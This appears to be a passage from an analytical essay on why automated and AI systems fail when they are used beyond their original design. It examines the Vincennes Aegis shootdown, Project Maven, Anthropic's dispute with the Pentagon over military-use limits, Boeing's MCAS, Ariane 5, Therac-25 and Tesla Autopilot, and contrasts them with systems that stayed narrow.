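The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* says that Aegis was designed to fight the Soviet Union in the open ocean as part of a large carrier group. In 1988 the Navy sent Vincennes to the Persian Gulf, where American ships were protecting merchant shipping during the Iran-Iraq War.

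The Navy had a good reason to send an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was the best available defence against Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could be launched from land with a few minutes' notice. But 18 commercial air routes also crossed the area, covering at least half the navigable water, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The airport at Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, served both airliners and fighter jets.

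On 3 July, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew identified the Airbus as an F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, without getting a reply. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. Its computer tapes later showed how far the crew's reports had departed from the data:

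| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing past 12,000 feet | Descending |
| Identification signal | A code used by civilian aircraft | A code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Path | Inside the airway, about three nautical miles from its centre | Turning into an attack position |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked very well and "functioned as designed". If Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired. Fogarty thought that stress had led some of the crew to unconsciously fit new information to their belief that the aircraft was an F-14. On this account, Aegis's abilities had not changed and its information was right, so the case only partly supports the scope explanation.

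However, a design can work as intended and still be unsuitable for a new setting. The false F-14 signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the equipment that read identification signals did not follow it automatically and kept reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. That mistake could hardly have happened in the middle of an ocean. The large screens in front of Rogers also couldn't show altitude, which matters more when an aircraft appears only 47 nautical miles away and time is short.

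The Navy had reassessed some of this. It had revised the rules on when captains could fire and briefed arriving ships on the threats and on commercial traffic in general terms. Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, though this put an inexperienced officer in a job that might have provided a second check. The crew had trained extensively for mines, but the Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach* reports that they paid little attention to unidentified aircraft in commercial air lanes. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were still designed mainly for the open ocean. He recommended training with real or simulated airliners nearby and redesigning the screens.

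David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, blamed the behaviour of Vincennes. He said other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Carlson had seen the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat, which suggests the mistake was not inevitable, even in the crowded Gulf. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Airbus was not heading for Sides and Vincennes was in the middle of a gun battle.

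*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, uses Fogarty's data to examine another possibility, a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner's track was first numbered 4474 and later 4131. Two minutes before the missiles hit, 4474 referred to another aircraft, 110 nautical miles away. Anyone who looked up the old number on the computer would have received accurate information about the wrong plane. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two tracks shared a number, but someone could still have used an outdated one.

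The most reasonable conclusion is that the crew had less time and more ways to make mistakes in the new setting, and then misread good information. A later accident suggests that the setting should not be given too much weight. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also equipped with Aegis, shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea while escorting an aircraft carrier, a mission much closer to what Aegis was built for. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the accident preventable, despite constant missile and drone threats. Task & Purpose quotes an assessment that the ship's crew were not adequately trained or proficient.

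### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Maven started as a much more modest tool than Patriot and Aegis, which were finished weapons before they got new missions. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, created it in a memo of 26 April 2017. Its first task was to detect and label objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Work also wanted the project to speed up the military's use of AI generally, so the Pentagon never promised that Maven would stay narrow.

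Google, an early supplier, said in 2018 that its technology flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Thousands of employees signed a letter objecting that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once it had been delivered. Google then decided not to renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Its assurances may have been accurate about its own software, but they could not bind the Pentagon or later suppliers.

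Maven then grew in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon starts Maven to label objects in drone video |
| 2023 | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency takes over much of the work on imagery |
| February 2024 | An official at US Central Command says that AI has helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria |
| May 2024 | The Army awards Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines several kinds of intelligence |
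| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the limit to about $1.3 billion |
| February 2026 | Maven helps US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in Iran |

The early steps required little new ability. Software that can find a truck in a video for an analyst can also find one for someone choosing what to bomb. People used the software's output differently, so a safety case based on its ability to recognise objects could have stayed accurate while the consequences of a mistake became far worse. The later system also had broader capabilities, because it combined many sources and reportedly included Anthropic's general model Claude by the time of the Iran war.

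The Central Command official, Schuyler Moore, said in 2024 that people reviewed the AI's suggestions, and that software for recommending the order of attack had often done worse than people in an exercise. The Pentagon has also tried to control scope extension directly. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires a new senior review for some weapons if their mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. But the directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement, so software that recommends targets to a person can gain a lot of influence without triggering that review.

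The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

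These explanations could all be partly right. An old record that wrongly listed the building as a military site could have led to the same strike in a war planned entirely on paper. But an AI system can pass on an old record quickly, and people may check it less carefully if the system is usually right. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though each target may have received more attention than that, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. To find out whether Maven contributed, investigators would need to know when someone last checked the school's record, what the software displayed and what the person who approved the strike did with that information.

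Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision in such strikes. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A supplier in that position can't check whether a customer is keeping its model within agreed limits, so it has to rely on the contract and what the customer chooses to reveal.

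### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over such a contract. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million, but it did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to a wide range of military work but refused to give up the two exceptions.

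Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. This is a serious objection, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. However, US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Allowing "any lawful use" would therefore have replaced a fixed limit with one the customer could change.

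On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

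This was a direct test of narrow authority under pressure, with mixed results. Anthropic kept its limits despite the risk of losing a major customer. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier, so the limits applied only to Claude, not to military AI as a whole. For premise 3, it matters whether the claim is about one model or the larger system that contains it. Claude's reported use in Iran after the break also suggests that a customer can't quickly remove a model its work depends on, which gives both sides a reason to avoid enforcing a limit during a war.

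The two exceptions would not have kept Claude out of target selection either. A weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves each strike, no matter how much of the preparation the AI has done. The main safeguard is then the person's check, and the Patriot crews had shown how weak such a check can be when people have little time and have learned to trust the machine.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted all lawful uses but said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and that its own safety software and staff would be involved. A technical limit like this is harder to remove quietly than a sentence in a contract, because a drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a distant data centre. It would do much less to limit a model that recommends targets to people at a headquarters, where the connection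 is reliable.

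## Accident and programme records: industrial systems used beyond their first design

Civilian engineers rarely have to give a system a new mission within weeks, as armies do in wartime, and regulators often have to approve their work first. Even so, accident inquiries have found outdated safety assumptions in airliners, rockets and hospital machines. Most of these cases involve no AI, but they are useful because the software did one simple job throughout, so hidden general abilities can't explain the failures.

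### Boeing's MCAS

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which sat higher and further forward than those on earlier 737s. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engine housings added lift, and pilots could pull it up further with less force than the rules required. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

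Boeing first designed MCAS for windup turns, which are fast turns that keep getting tighter. Test pilots fly them to check an aircraft's handling, but airline pilots almost never do. In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to correct it. The stabiliser had to move further at low speed because the tail has less effect when air flows over it slowly.

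| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| Trigger | Steep angle to the oncoming air, plus high g-force | Steep angle alone |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing dropped the g-force condition because slow flight produces no unusual g-force. But the condition had also protected the aircraft against a single broken sensor, because a false angle reading doesn't create g-force. The MAX had two angle sensors, and MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Two full activations in a row could now move the stabiliser through most of its nose-down range.

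Boeing should have redone its *functional hazard assessment*, in which engineers work out how dangerous it would be if a function failed or acted at the wrong time. Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activations in a simulator and rated the danger in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. Boeing kept the rating for the more powerful version of MCAS. It never tested in the simulator the failure that later happened, in which one false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and also set off several alarms.

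The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two earlier warnings. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle sensor.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to nine seconds at a time. Whenever the pilots corrected it, the software waited five seconds and started again. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the FAA had advised after the first crash, but the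 plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the motor. So Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis, but it was far too optimistic for a crew that had never heard of MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

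The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to help review its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, which requires a maker to reassess only the parts it changes and anything those changes affect. They found that the rule worked for separate changes, but worked poorly for assessing the cumulative effect of many changes and how pilots would cope. They also asked whether poor communication had let MCAS grow unnoticed from "a relatively benign system" into an aggressive one. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), they concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge how Boeing planned to certify it.

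Both versions of MCAS had narrow authority because they could only tilt one part of the tail. A bigger tilt and a false reading were enough to cause the harm. A safety case based on narrow authority therefore has to state what kind of action the system can take and how large that action can be, and somebody has to redo the case when that limit changes.

### Ariane 5 and a number that grew too large

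Ariane 5 was a different vehicle from its predecessor but used almost exactly the same software. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes a normal flight for 36 seconds, after which both units that tracked the rocket's motion failed. The rocket then swerved, broke up and exploded.

Engineers had taken these units from Ariane 4, a reliable earlier rocket. One program in the units aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown they had stopped late. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the program after lift-off, but the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

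The program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, stored it in 64 bits and then converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which could only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. A larger value wouldn't fit, which is called an *overflow*. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had found seven conversions that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, to save computing time, because they believed the values could never get that high.

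They were right about Ariane 4. Its horizontal speed built up slowly, and the alignment program stopped long before the value came near the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. As an invented example, if the value had reached 10,000 on Ariane 4, it would have reached 50,000 at the same point on Ariane 5, above the limit of 32,767.

The backup unit could not take over, because it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The designers had expected random hardware faults, and shutting down a unit and switching to its backup makes sense for those. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist. The alignment program was due to switch off about ten seconds later.

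The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody had tested the unit on a simulation of it. When investigators later ran a simulation with the real flight path, they reproduced the failure. Even a thorough examination of the software alone could not have shown that it was safe, because its safety had depended on how Ariane 4 flew.

Owners of AI products can make the same mistake when they move a specialised model to a new setting. For example, a hospital might take a model that reads scans at an adult clinic and use it on children. The model would have the same abilities, so premise 3 (the system will go on lacking the dangerous ability or power) would hold in the narrowest sense. But the old setting may have kept the model's weaknesses from causing harm.

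### Therac-25 and the missing hardware

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed how it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. The great danger was that the strong beam would reach a patient without the target in place. AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the earlier machines' software and relied on software in place of much of the protective hardware.

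At a clinic in Texas in 1986, an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds, while the machine's magnets were still adjusting. One part of the software missed the correction, and the machine fired the wrong beam. A second fault involved a counter that went back to zero each time it passed 255. When the counter was at zero, the software skipped its check of the machine's position. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with nothing in its way.

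The Therac-20 had the first fault too. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that its fuses blew more often whenever new students started using it, probably because they typed in unusual ways. The hardware shut off the beam each time, so a potentially fatal software error had looked like a minor electrical problem. The software's good record had depended partly on the hardware.

AECL's safety analysis made this harder to see. In it, AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but left out programming errors. Keep The Future Human's chapter on tool AI calls for a stated probability of failure, but such a figure is of very little use if it omits the most likely cause.

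Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents and that information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The case is also unusual. Leveson and Turner say most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as an overlooked condition, rather than from coding errors. MCAS and Ariane 5 fit that description better, since their software did what its designers had specified.

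A company can repeat AECL's mistake with a chatbot behind a filter. If customers have seen no dangerous answers in two years, the model may be safe, or the filter may have blocked a dangerous answer every week. The company should check the filter's records before it removes the filter or moves the model into a product without one. Leveson adds in a later article, *The Therac-25*, that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups too, which makes them less independent.

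### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a narrow system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Many drivers have used it on roads it wasn't designed for or without paying attention. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using it had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles.

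NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 106 crashes that investigators could assess in detail. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be drivers using the system where the owner's manual warned of limitations, for example on roads that weren't limited-access highways, or in rain, snow or ice. In about half, the driver reacted too little or too late.

All 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles happened on limited-access highways, where Tesla intended Autopilot to be used. So keeping Autopilot on its intended roads would have prevented some crashes, but not the ones that prompted the investigation. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The car's check on drivers was also weak. It detected hands on the wheel, but in 37 of 43 crashes with enough data, the driver's hands were on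 the wheel in the last second.

By the time the investigation closed in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half as unrelated or impossible to assess. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of them:

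| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the crashes for which investigators had braking data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA also compared Tesla with other carmakers and called it an outlier. Autopilot was easy to switch on, resisted drivers who tried to steer, and had a name that suggested drivers weren't needed. NHTSA's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which had led to foreseeable misuse.

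These figures don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because they count crashes but not the miles driven without one. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve airbags. The evidence about drivers' attention is much stronger, because it comes from video and car data.

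Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, since its cars can determine their location. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, recommended such limits to carmakers in 2017. Tesla relied mainly on the manual, warnings and the driver. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars for a software update with stronger warnings, and Teslarati quotes a plan for extra checks when drivers use the steering feature off limited-access highways. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether the update works. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the cars had the update by January 2026.

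Attention has since shifted to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can change lanes and obey traffic lights but still needs a driver's supervision. In 2021 Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, using software to detect when their view was poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Like the maker of the Therac-25, Tesla had removed hardware and relied on software to make up for it, although radar has weaknesses of its own and might not have prevented these crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA widened the investigation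 to about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

Some drivers apparently still trust these systems enough to fall asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos that seem to show drivers asleep, 17 of them from 2026. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported on federal filings about such crashes, though heavy redactions limit what the public can learn from these records.

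A crash in Katy, Texas, is a good reason not to assign blame too early. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had been using FSD, but according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicated that he had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph.

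Tesla is also removing the driver. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and it plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A safety case for FSD with a driver depends partly on the driver's attention, so millions of miles of supervised driving are limited evidence that a car is safe when nobody can take over.

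### Automation that kept to its job

Some automated systems have done the same job for decades. Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which became standard on large US passenger aircraft in the early 1990s. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, uses their replies to estimate how soon they will come close, and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. It does not give these instructions near the ground, where a descent could be fatal.

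Most changes to TCAS have made it better at preventing mid-air collisions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite. A later version is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't follow them. Engineers developed a separate version for large drones, with its own standard, rather than assume the airliner version would be adequate. But TCAS has also gained authority on some Airbus aircraft, where the autopilot can now carry out its instructions.

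Lifts are an even older example. Modern controllers use computers to decide which car answers each call. Building owners can upgrade this software without much danger because a mechanical device clamps a car to its rails if it descends too fast, whatever the controller does. AECL removed this kind of independent protection from the Therac-25. Building rules had usually forbidden people to escape from fires by lift. When architects wanted to allow it, code writers added requirements for emergency power and protection against smoke and water.

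The anti-lock function of car brakes stayed narrow, but the equipment was later used for more than that. Anti-lock brakes went on sale in 1978 to stop wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. In the 1990s, engineers used the same sensors and valves for stability control, which can brake a single wheel to stop a skid even if the driver hasn't touched the pedal. This gave the equipment much more authority over the car, and it went very well. Stability control prevents many fatal crashes, and the United States made it compulsory on new cars by the 2012 model year.

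Four things seem to have discouraged people from widening these systems, and products built on foundation models have fewer of them:

| What discourages widening | In TCAS, lifts and anti-lock brakes | In a product built on a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware | A lift can only move up and down | Mostly missing, because a new instruction can add a task |
| Costly recertification | Regulators or standards bodies examine important changes | Missing for most office and consumer software, but present in medicine |
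| Liability | The maker can expect claims after an injury | Present, but the model's supplier and the product's owner may dispute who is responsible |
| Little to gain | Few people would pay for a lift that does something else | Missing, because each extra task can bring in customers |

Changes to TCAS are also restrained because two aircraft on a collision course have to coordinate their manoeuvres, and an airline that changed its own version could make it incompatible with everyone else's. A shop, by contrast, can give its chatbot a new task without anyone's agreement, except perhaps the model supplier's.

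Fixed hardware is probably the most important of the four, since it works even when nobody is watching. Companies can imitate it with technical barriers, such as withholding a password from an agent. But an administrator may need only a minute to hand over the password, while converting a lift into a crane would require construction work.

Expensive recertification discourages some changes, but it can also encourage companies to describe large changes as small ones. Boeing had a strong reason to present the MAX as a small change from the previous 737, because a new type of aircraft would have needed a longer review and more pilot training. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million a plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Waymo's permits for new territory are harder to avoid, because regulators can easily tell whether its cars are driving in Los Angeles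 or San Francisco.

Liability cases take years. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a woman. The driver was using Autopilot on a road that was not a limited-access highway. He dropped his phone, reached for it and ran through a T-junction. Tesla sold millions more cars in the six years between the crash and the verdict.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

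Accident investigators know which assumption failed, so the missing check looks obvious to them. The engineers had to choose which of thousands of assumptions to check, and most of those assumptions were fine. Reusing proven software is usually sensible, and Ariane 5 later made more than 100 flights. Boeing had also modified the 737 many times before the MAX.

Accident inquiries can mislead readers about how risky it is to skip a reassessment. Suppose companies extend 1,000 systems and skip the full reassessment for 100 of them. Two of those 100 later have a serious accident, as does one of the other 900. Of the systems that weren't fully reassessed, 98% had no serious accident. But readers of the inquiries might conclude that skipping a reassessment usually ends in disaster, because investigators would find a skipped one behind two of the three accidents. The investigators would still be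 right to object, because skipping the reassessment made an accident 18 times as likely.

The stable systems are not representative either. TCAS and lifts come to mind because they are famous and have lasted, while products that stayed narrow until customers abandoned them are easy to forget. TCAS is also safety equipment, and lifts depend on such equipment, so their makers have had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

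Some of these failures were harder to foresee than others. Before the first crash, it would have taken some imagination to picture a crew fighting MCAS while several alarms sounded, though asking what happens when a single sensor fails is routine in aviation. On Ariane 5, running the old guidance unit on a simulation of the new flight path would have revealed the 16-bit overflow even if no one had suspected it. Patriot crews could have found their clock problem by leaving a battery on for 100 hours in a test. An owner who moves an AI system to a new job can do the same kind of test by running the whole product, filters included, on the new job's real inputs before anyone relies on its answers.
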